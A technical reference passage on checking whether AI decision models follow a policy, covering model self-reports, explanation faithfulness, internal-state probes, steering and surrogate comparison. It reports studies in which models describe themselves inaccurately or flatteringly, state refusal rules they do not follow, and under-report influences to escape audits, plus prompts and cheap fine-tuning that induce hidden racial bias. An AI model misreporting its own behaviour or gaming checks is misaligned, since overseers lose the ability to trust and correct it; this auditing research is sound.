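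Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained more encouraging results by training known preferences into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for facts such as ceiling height and floor area, and preferred the option with the higher total

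*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is one of the facts, rescaled to a common range. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights that the trained models actually applied, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models before training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the estimated weights, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Even at 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so any single reported weight may be far off.

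Training the models on the true weights for half the characters improved their reports on the other half, to correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues know of no correlation in people higher than about 0.80. They do not claim that the models introspect, since learning the preferences might also have taught the models to describe them correctly.

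*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report their new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, a result the researchers cannot explain.

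In a tuned version of the largest model, accurate reporting developed much later than accurate choosing:

| Stage of training | Choices vs intended weights | Reports vs choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A benefit office could easily deploy a model at the first of these stages. The model would apply a consistent rule when deciding cases, but its description of that rule would be nearly useless.

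A model's report of its rule might be accurate only by coincidence. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the same process as the model's decisions. To look for grounding, they scored how much each trained component contributed to the decisions and to the reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 matched models that did not. The similarity values of the two groups overlap, so the measure cannot yet establish whether a particular model's report is grounded.

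### Naming the fact that mattered most

A checker may want the reason for a single decision instead of a full set of weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high.

To infer what drove the choices, they fitted a logistic model to each language model's earlier decisions:

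log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄.

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, and each *d* is A's rating minus B's on one attribute, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. Each *β* is a weight estimated from the decisions, and *β*₀ captures any general preference for the option labelled A. An attribute's contribution to one decision is its weight times the difference, *βd*. With invented weights, a choice between two drugs might look like this:

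| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | High | Medium | +1 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 1.0 | Low | High | −2 | −2.0 |
| Durability | 0.5 | High | Low | +2 | +1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |

If *β*₀ is zero, the total is 0.5 and the probability of choosing A is about 62%. The logistic model therefore predicts A, and efficacy is the driver because it contributes most in A's favour. Safety has a larger contribution, but it favours B.

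Across four small or mid-sized language models, each with and without reasoning, the logistic models predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute the language model named matched the inferred driver in only 61.0% of cases. Guessing would do worse, matching about a third of the time if three attributes favoured the chosen option.

Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes made similar contributions. In the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The logistic model could also be wrong about the driver, so Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by deleting one attribute at a time. Deleting the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, while deleting the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The named attributes often mattered,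 but past choices were a better guide to which attribute mattered most.

"What mattered most?" is a poor question for a benefit with six required conditions. If a man of 30 with £9,000 in savings fails on both age and capital, neither reason matters more. The checker should ask the model what it would decide if he had £1,000, and then run that case. The section on credit covers similar problems with the reasons lenders give for refusing mortgages.

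Explanations of single decisions can still help to predict others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make and explain yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an employee was likely to leave. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of avoidable error that the explanation removed:

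(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the error. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that outsiders lack.

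However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. These misleading explanations were not generally concentrated on sensitive facts. In the income task, they were about 1.4 times as common when education differed between the two cases, while differences in sex, race or age had no effect. The models may simply have struggled to describe how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

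### Descriptions that would fit any model

Models' general statements about their own behaviour are less reliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The study covered nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

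| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. The largest models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the new description partly fitted the model as it was before fine-tuning. The same could happen to a checker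 who trains a model to report its weights.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. In their study, the model explained one decision, and the explanation helped to predict a similar one. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. They suggest that such a rate is harder to report because the model does not represent it while processing any single prompt.

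Self-descriptions also proved too generic to help other models imitate the ones that wrote them. Babu and colleagues had ten models describe themselves, gave the descriptions to other models as instructions, and compared the answers of describer and imitator on 110 two-way choices. Their similarity score is 1 when two models choose each option equally often on every question. A model scored 0.979 against a second run of itself and about 0.89 against unrelated models. On average, the self-descriptions did not raise the score above 0.89, whether they were 100 or 2,000 words long.

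Listing the author's answers to all 110 questions raised the score to between 0.955 and 0.960, so the receiving models could follow instructions. But a list of answers doesn't state a general rule, and when the researchers listed answers to half the questions and tested the models on the other half, they again found no gain.

Self-descriptions did work when the author had an explicit policy in its prompt. The researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words, one of which favoured caution and deference. Giving another model the policy raised its similarity to the author by 0.198, and giving it the author's self-description instead raised it by 0.185. Models can therefore restate a rule they have just read well enough for another model to apply it, but this does not establish that they can state a rule they learned in training.

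### Stated safety rules against behaviour

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) applied the full procedure to the safety rules of four models. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, a model answered five questions in a fresh conversation: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the phrasing of a request matters, and what its policy is in one sentence. A judging model classified each answer as an absolute refusal, a refusal with stated conditions, a rule that also depends on phrasing, or too vague to test. A program then predicted whether the model would refuse each test prompt, and Mittal compared the predictions with the model's responses.

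| Model | Categories with a claimed absolute refusal | Categories too vague to test | Consistency with stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

In most failures, the model's stated rule was to always refuse, but it answered the request. DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse "religious proselytizing", but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. o4-mini had the highest consistency score, partly because the score leaves out the 13 categories for which it stated no usable rule. Counting those as failures would lower its score to 0.57.

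The low scores may exaggerate the problem. The questions referred to categories by name, and DeepSeek may have taken "proselytizing" to mean something more coercive than a Facebook post. Mittal also acknowledges that the questions may push models to make more absolute statements than they otherwise would. DeepSeek also served as the judge, including of its own rules, but GPT-4o agreed with 43 of those 45 classifications. A benefit office can avoid most of the ambiguity over categories by asking about amounts, ages and distances.

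### Choosing which claims to verify

A model can also score each fact by how much it affected a decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define a fact's true influence, *Δ*, as the chance that replacing it with another value changes the answer. If half of the replacement distances would turn an award into a refusal, the influence of distance is 0.5. The checker estimates it from *n* replacements and penalises the model by the squared difference between its reported influence, *r*, and the estimate. The expected penalty is

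(*r* − *Δ*)² + *Δ*(1 − *Δ*)/*n*.

The second term is sampling noise, which the model cannot avoid if the checker tests that fact. With an influence of 0.5 and three replacements, even a truthful report has an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083.

Checking mainly the facts that the model reports as important rewards under-reporting, because a fact with a reported influence of zero escapes the check and therefore the penalty. In a simulation, an agent that always chose the best-scoring report set 36.9% of the influences to zero. If the chance of a check does not depend on the report, the noise is the same whatever the model reports, and a truthful report has the lowest expected penalty. Spreading 10% of the checks evenly over all facts made about 98% of the simulated reports truthful.

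Five real language models followed these incentives when the researchers listed the payoff of each possible report, but much less when the models had to work out the payoffs themselves. The incentives may therefore matter little in a one-off check, but more if a developer trains a model on the scores. A simpler reason to test facts that the model calls irrelevant is that one of them may be an extra condition.

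As with a dedicated test set, the checker should use claims that meet every condition other than the one being tested. If a claimant fails two conditions, changing any single fact still leaves a refusal, so no fact appears to influence the decision.

### How far to trust a stated rule

The evidence favours asking narrow questions about a few named facts, using a large model that has learned its rule thoroughly. The benefit only partly fits these conditions. Its facts are few and measurable, but the models' best reports in these experiments were about weighted sums of five numbers, whereas the benefit has cut-offs, an exception and a distance condition that reverses with the type of patient. A model may also have learned to give false explanations, which the section on planted rules covers.

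A stated rule is therefore a hypothesis. If it differs from the policy, for example by giving a single pension age for both sexes, the checker can use the difference to choose which cases to run. The checker should still run the full check when the stated rule matches the policy, because the model could have copied the rule from the prompt, or produced it from general knowledge of how such benefits work, while ignoring age in its decisions.

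## Reading the model's internal states

A checker who has a copy of the model can also examine the numbers it computes while reaching a decision. A language model processes a claim in layers. For each word, every layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called the internal state, and passes it to the next layer. The checker usually cannot see these states if a company offers the model only through an online service.

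### Finding information with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one fact from the internal state. Suppose a checker wants to know whether the state records that the patient is an out-patient. They run several thousand hospital-visit claims through the model, save the state at the last word of each, and label it 1 for an out-patient and 0 for an in-patient. From these examples, the probe learns to estimate the probability of an out-patient as

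*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Here *h* is the state, *w* holds a learned weight for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. The checker then measures the probe's accuracy on new claims.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the model's internal state contains the information, but not that the decision depends on it. The claimant's letter mentioned an out-patient appointment, so some trace of it in the state would be unsurprising. A probe could read the distance to the hospital perfectly from the model's states even if the model awards the benefit at any distance.

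Probes are more useful for diagnosing a fault that other tests have found. If a model ignores age but a probe can read age from its later layers, the information reached those layers but the model didn't use it. If the probe fails, the model may have lost the information, or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. A probe can also suggest whether the model has combined two facts. A weighted sum of distance and patient type can't represent the distance condition, for the same reason that a scorecard can't. So if a linear probe can accurately read from a layer whether the condition is met, the model has probably computed this by that layer, though the result may still not affect the decision.

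A probe may also learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the state. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, for example by giving each distinct word a random part of speech. The checker trains the same kind of probe on these labels and calculates

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

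The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe's selectivity is low, its accuracy may not reflect the information of interest. But random labels are an imperfect control. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random word labels, only 20 points below its score on the real labels, although it had ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. One possible reason is that the states identify each word, which helps a probe learn any label attached to that word.

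A probe trained on benefit claims needs a control for shortcuts. If most out-patient claims arrive on one version of the form, the probe may recognise only the form. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a state's position in a chain of reasoning similarly helped to predict its label. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so these probes could learn only from position. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls. A checker could shuffle labels among claims on the same version of the form.

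### Testing whether the decision uses the information

Gradient attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. The gradient is the rate at which the model's score for an award would change if one input changed slightly, so

effect ≈ gradient × (new value − old value).

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all inputs at once. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. A model with a sharp capital limit gives the same score at £1,000 and £1,001, so the gradient there is zero, even though a claimant with £4,000 in savings would lose the benefit.

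Activation patching is an experiment in which the checker runs the model on two versions of a claim, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and sees whether the decision changes. Testing every part this way takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with coefficients from a method that passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, relevance patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.006 for the gradient estimates.

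Steering adds a direction to the state:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

The direction *v* is often the average state for one group of cases minus the average for another, and *α* sets how far the intervention moves the state along it. If the decision changes, the direction can affect it, at least at that value of *α*.

Three other tools help researchers find what to test. The logit lens translates a state from an intermediate layer into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, much as J-Miner's first step does. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that a person can recognise what each feature means. Circuit tracing maps which components or features influence which others as the model turns an input into a particular output. The section on planted rules reports how well such tools recover a known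 rule.

### Equal approvals, different internal states

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England economists Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied several of these tools to mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. One application in each pair had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. They prompted it to approve or deny each application as an expert underwriter but gave it no lending rules, so the study tests only whether the name affects the decision.

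The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a split that chance easily explains (*p* = 0.83). Given these counts, any true average gap is probably less than one percentage point. The model's confidence did not differ significantly between the groups either.

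Tripathy and Buckmann then averaged each group's states at the last word and subtracted one average from the other. The length of this difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret the growth as amplification of a racial signal. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the states at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it seems to have grown mainly because the states did.

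The steering test used 100 pairs and added between 5 and 40 times the average difference to the model's internal states. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Applications | Direction of the push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards Black names | At 40 times, almost all of 32 became refusals in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black name, approved | Towards White names | Few decisions changed |
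| White name, refused | Towards Black names | Few decisions changed |
| Black name, refused | Towards White names | Few decisions changed |

Pushes in the last layers had little effect. To test whether the signal there still mattered, Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. Adding ten times the difference from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into refusals. They conclude that the late signal remains relevant to the decision and that the model has learned to suppress its influence. But the late differences are longer, and the comparison used equal multiples instead of equal lengths, so the stronger effect may come partly from a bigger push.

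Differences between names from the same racial group were smaller and changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the effect depends on more than a change of name, but the study does not report rescaling these differences to the same length. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering mainly changed decisions on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did not reliably reverse decisions, because steering strong enough to have an effect made the output incoherent. Like Gemma, both models had equal approval rates across racial groups and a growing internal difference.

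Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to look for the racial signal in four layers. They searched for features that responded differently to the two groups of names after controlling for the financial facts, but the features they found had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread across many features, or an autoencoder with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it.

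They also tried to produce bias without changing the states directly. Another language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names while leaving those for White names about the same. The table gives the best instruction from each of four searches and the results on 500 new pairs.

| What the instruction tells the model to favour | White names approved | Black names approved |
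|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", judged partly by name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| A good fit between name and location | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Profiles that seem familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the instructions mentions race, but the two that produced the largest gaps tell the model to consider the name. The third is more worrying for a lender, because it does not mention names and could be mistaken for an ordinary underwriting guideline.

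Finally, the researchers added 5,888 parameters to the model and trained them on 500 pairs to make it refuse applicants with Black names. The model learned to do this, and the computing cost less than a dollar. Its fairness is therefore easy to undo, but fine-tuning might just as easily teach it to discriminate by the first letter of a name.

### Latent risk or compliance

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that tests of outputs can miss a latent risk, and recommend that audits also examine internal states. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) reach a similar conclusion about hiring in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They took the average internal state for sentences by self-described experts, subtracted the average for self-described novices, and scored candidates by how far their states lay in the resulting direction. The scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did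 not differ significantly. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards "novice" cut its hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%, while pushing it towards "expert" had no effect, so one-way effects are not limited to race. The direction may not represent competence in every model, because in Llama 3 8B the rejected candidates often had higher scores.

The other reading is that a model complies with a policy if its decisions do. By this reference's definition, Gemma showed no racial divergence on the tested prompt, except possibly among the 22 flips. Steering did not show otherwise. Adding the average difference once is roughly equivalent to replacing a White name with a Black one, which the paired applications had already shown to have no detectable average effect. Adding it 40 times changes the state by about 40% of its size, which no change of name would do.

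Such a large push may activate parts of the model that ordinary applications never use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often take states outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026) showed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. They then used a pronoun task to test an intervention method that learns which direction in the model's internal states to change. For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81 to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through the added pathways.

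Liu and Chen found little sign of this problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity, but the figure was about 30% in one test of Qwen2.5 7B. They multiplied average differences by at most 5, so the low rates do not show that multiplying them by 10 to 40 is safe. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) kept its interventions in Gemma 3 much closer to natural states, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A push 40% as long as the state and at right angles to it lowers the similarity to about 0.93.

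Damaging the model's state can also cause refusals by itself. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) deleted a random part of Gemma 2B's state as a control, and the model then rejected every applicant. A reversal from approval to refusal therefore needs a control, although random damage would not easily explain why only one direction worked in the mortgage study.

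Several experiments would help to separate the two readings:

1. Steer only as far as the states of real applicants differ. If decisions change, the signal probably matters in ordinary use.
2. Push in random directions of the same length, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did in a study of biased scoring, and rescale the differences between names from the same group to that length too.
3. Push approved applications with Black names further in the Black direction. If they also become refusals, the cause may be the size of the push instead of a change in the applicant's apparent race.
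4. Limit the later components to values they take on ordinary inputs, as Liu and Chen did, and see whether the effect survives.
5. Test many models on realistic new prompts, and see whether a stronger internal signal predicts more bias in their decisions.

Existing evidence does not favour using internal tests to predict changes in a model's output. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) changed a user's stated gender, age or race in requests for book, film and game recommendations. The rank correlation between the change in the model's internal state and the change in its recommendations rarely exceeded 0.22.

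Equal outcomes on one prompt do not always carry over to others. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less on simple hiring prompts, and that adding details about a real company raised the gap to as much as 11 points. The researchers found this by testing outputs. The gaps favoured Black candidates in every model, including Gemma 3 12B, whereas steering that model in the mortgage study had suggested a risk in the opposite direction. The tasks differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the steering result would have been a poor guide to the hiring bias.

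An internal difference is therefore a reason to test the model's decisions on more kinds of prompt, and to repeat those tests whenever someone changes the instructions or retrains the model. A checker should not report the difference as a divergence.

### Removing race and gender from the states

If biased decisions depend on an internal signal, removing it should reduce the bias. Nguyen and Tan tried this with invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. They searched for a part of Gemma 2B's internal state that, when copied from one applicant to another, had the same effect as changing the name. The best part matched the effect of a name change in 85% of admissions cases. Replacing that part with its average across applicants lowered a bias score, which runs from 0 (identical treatment of four racial groups) to 50, by 58% for admissions and 38% for hiring.

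They next tested whether a part found in one version of the admissions task would work in other settings:

| New setting | Original bias | After averaging race | After deleting a random part | Change in acceptance from averaging race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4 points |
| Applicant's details in a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37 points |
| Race stated explicitly | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | +21 points |

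The method also reduced bias in hiring, but deleting a random part of the state removed almost half as much bias as there was to begin with. It failed on the bulleted list because the model then rejected nearly everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire state worked about as well, so the improvement was not specific to the part that carried race.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. They found directions for race and gender in short invented scenarios, and moved every state to the midpoint between the groups:

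*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h* − *m*)*u*.

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *u*·*h* is the state's position along it, and *m* is the midpoint. They made this change at every word and layer. It carried over to real CVs with company details, where the remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The two studies used different models and edited the states in different ways, so it is unclear why only one method carried over reliably.

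In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) used a steering vector to reduce racial gaps in lending by 33% on average and by up to 70%.

Removing a signal can also have unwanted effects. According to *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing features linked to race reduced bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones. Lu and colleagues shrank the internal difference between groups by a factor of up to eight, but the recommendations for those groups became less alike in every condition they tested.

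## Comparing the recovered rules with the policy

To turn a fitted tree, or a rule that the model states about itself, into a list of divergences, the checker takes five steps:

1. Write the recovered rule and the reference policy in terms of the same facts.
2. Find the regions, or groups of cases, where the two give different decisions.
3. Measure what share of cases falls in each region.
4. Generate new cases from each region.
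5. Run those cases on the original model, and count only the divergences that its own decisions confirm.

### Finding the regions

An extracted tree for the hospital-visit benefit might split on the number of contributions paid, while the reference policy lists five separate years. The checker can convert those five facts into a count, but some rules can't be converted this way. For example, variables such as *hate* in the scorecards of Gao and colleagues are not facts in a platform's policy, so the platform could compare the two only by their results on the same texts.

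Steging and colleagues list value ranges that allow about 52 billion possible claims for the benefit. But the decisions of a tree or a policy change only at cut-offs, so the checker can treat all values between two adjacent cut-offs as one. If the tree has age cut-offs at 55 and 60 and the policy has them at 60 and 65, there are four age groups. An ordinary program can then cover every claim by trying 512 combinations.

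For rules with too many combinations to list, the checker can use a logic solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The formula may include numbers. The checker uses the solver to search for a claim that would be awarded under the tree but refused under the policy, and then for the reverse.

When asked a single broad question, a solver may return a case that does not isolate the disagreement. *MANTRA* (2026) reports this problem from comparing two formal versions of the same document. Asking about one condition at a time is better, such as by requesting a claimant who fails only the age condition and still gets an award. A solver can also return the smallest set of conditions that conflict, which Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, use to name the legal clause involved.

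Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied a solver to models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. One requirement was that a model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. Kumar explains the method with a toy model that adds the outputs of two small trees and predicts sliding if the total is above zero. For deep groundwater, the totals are:

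| Distance to a river bank or similar edge | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 km | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 |
| 1 km or more | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 | 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 |

The toy model breaks the requirement at every deep site within 1 km of an edge, and the solver would return one such site as proof. Kumar's main model had 100 trees and was 82.5% accurate. The solver found a violation of each of four requirements within a second, but one query on another model took 22 minutes. At one site where the model broke the groundwater requirement, attribution scores ranked groundwater depth last of the four facts, so an engineer who read only the scores would have had little reason to object.

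Kumar could give the solver the whole model because it consisted of trees. With a language model, the solver can examine only a surrogate, so the checker still has to run the cases the solver finds on the language model itself.

### Measuring a region

Some regions contain almost no real cases, so the checker needs to know how many cases each region contains. For example, one of Kumar's requirements covered sites with weak shaking that were far from any edge, and only four sites in the training data fit that description.

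Usman, Wang and colleagues (2019) measure regions in *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* by counting every possible case that satisfies a formula. They count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" decisions separately. Their trees scored well on test sets but often much worse over all possible cases, probably because "yes" cases made up half of each test set but are very rare among all possible cases. Even with a low error rate, wrong "yes" decisions could therefore outnumber right ones. Their method works only on yes-or-no facts, but *QuantifyML* (2021) extends it to other inputs, such as ages and distances.

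These counts cover possible cases, so they don't measure how many claimants a region affects. To estimate that number, the checker can count the matching claims in a random sample of the office's files.

### How far the surrogate can mislead

A surrogate copies the model imperfectly, so the model may follow the policy where the surrogate departs from it. To limit the possible error, define the disagreement between two rules *f* and *g* as the probability that they decide a case differently:

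*d*(*f*, *g*) = P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)),

where *x* is a random case from a stated population. This is not the same as the difference between two error rates, as the definitions in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) make clear. Two rules that each decide 5% of claims wrongly have equal error rates, but they disagree on 10% of claims if their errors never coincide.

Disagreement obeys the triangle inequality, which *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025) states for trained classifiers:

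*d*(*f*, *h*) ≤ *d*(*f*, *g*) + *d*(*g*, *h*).

The reason is that if *f* and *h* decide a case differently, *g* cannot agree with both. Now let *m* be the model, *s* the surrogate and *p* the reference policy. The disagreement between model and surrogate, *d*(*m*, *s*), is 1 − fidelity. Using the inequality twice gives

*d*(*m*, *p*) ≤ *d*(*s*, *p*) + *d*(*m*, *s*) and *d*(*s*, *p*) ≤ *d*(*m*, *p*) + *d*(*m*, *s*),

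and therefore

|*d*(*m*, *p*) − *d*(*s*, *p*)| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

Suppose the fidelity is 97%. If the surrogate departs from the policy on 8% of cases, the model departs from it on 5 to 11%, so the model certainly departs from the policy on some cases. If the surrogate departs on only 2%, the model's range is 0 to 5%, so the model might not depart from the policy at all.

The bound still holds if the policy allows several verdicts for some cases, as long as *d*(*m*, *p*) and *d*(*s*, *p*) count only decisions outside the allowed set. If every case has only one correct verdict, the lower end in the 2% example rises to 1%, because a model that followed the policy exactly would disagree with the surrogate on 2% of cases, not 3%.

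In this bound, fidelity must be the share of decisions that match. For yes-or-no tasks, Bastani and colleagues report an *F*₁ score, which ignores cases where both answers are "no", so it can't be used here. All the quantities in the bound must also be measured on the same population of cases.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a checker extracts this tree from a model that decides the hospital-visit benefit:

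- Refuse anyone who fails the contributions, spouse, absence or capital condition.
- Of the rest, refuse women under 55 and men under 60.
- Award the benefit to everyone else.

The tree's age cut-offs are five years too low, and it leaves out distance. Everyone who qualifies under the policy also gets an award under the tree, so the solver finds only wrongful awards. These fall into three regions, all among claimants who meet the contributions, spouse, absence and capital conditions. The table gives each region's share of those claimants, assuming their ages, distances and other facts are spread evenly over their ranges. The last column gives invented results for running the original model on 40 random claims from each region.

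| Region | Share | Awards by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 55 to 59 or man of 60 to 64, at any distance | 5.0% | 30 of 40 |
| Old enough, in-patient 50 miles or more away | 9.6% | 21 of 40 |
| Old enough, out-patient less than 50 miles away | 9.4% | 40 of 40 |

The model made wrongful awards in all three regions, so each contains confirmed divergences. The other 29 claims are false alarms because the tree predicted a wrongful award but the model correctly refused.

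Suppose all 29 involve hospitals more than 75 miles away. The model may then have a 75-mile limit that the tree left out. If so, it would also refuse the spouses of out-patients beyond that distance, who qualify under the policy. The comparison did not flag these claims because the tree agrees with the policy on them. The checker runs 40 such claims through the model, which refuses them all.

The checker found this limit because the claims were spread randomly across each region. A solver's examples might not have shown it, since they often lie close to a cut-off. Several of Kumar's examples were within 2 centimetres of the 5-metre groundwater limit.

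If the model's rule is the tree plus the 75-mile limit, the model diverges from the policy on 22.8% of claims that meet the other four conditions, and the tree diverges on 24.0%. The tree agrees with the model on 89.3% of these claims, so the model's divergence rate must be within 10.7 percentage points of the tree's. The resulting range, 13.3% to 34.7%, contains the model's 22.8% but is wide.

On claims drawn evenly from the full range of every fact, the same tree has a fidelity of 99.85%, because only about 1 claim in 71 meets the four conditions. A checker who combined this fidelity with the 24.0% would conclude that the model diverges on 23.9 to 24.2% of claims. The true figure lies outside that range because the fidelity and the 24.0% come from different populations.

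### False alarms and missed divergences

When the only decisions are award and refuse, and each case has one correct verdict, every mismatch between surrogate and model is either a false alarm or a missed divergence. In a false alarm, the surrogate departs from the policy and the model follows it. In a missed divergence, the model departs from the policy and the surrogate follows it. Therefore

model's divergence = surrogate's divergence − false alarms + missed divergences.

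In the example, this is 24.0 − 5.9 + 4.7 = 22.8%.

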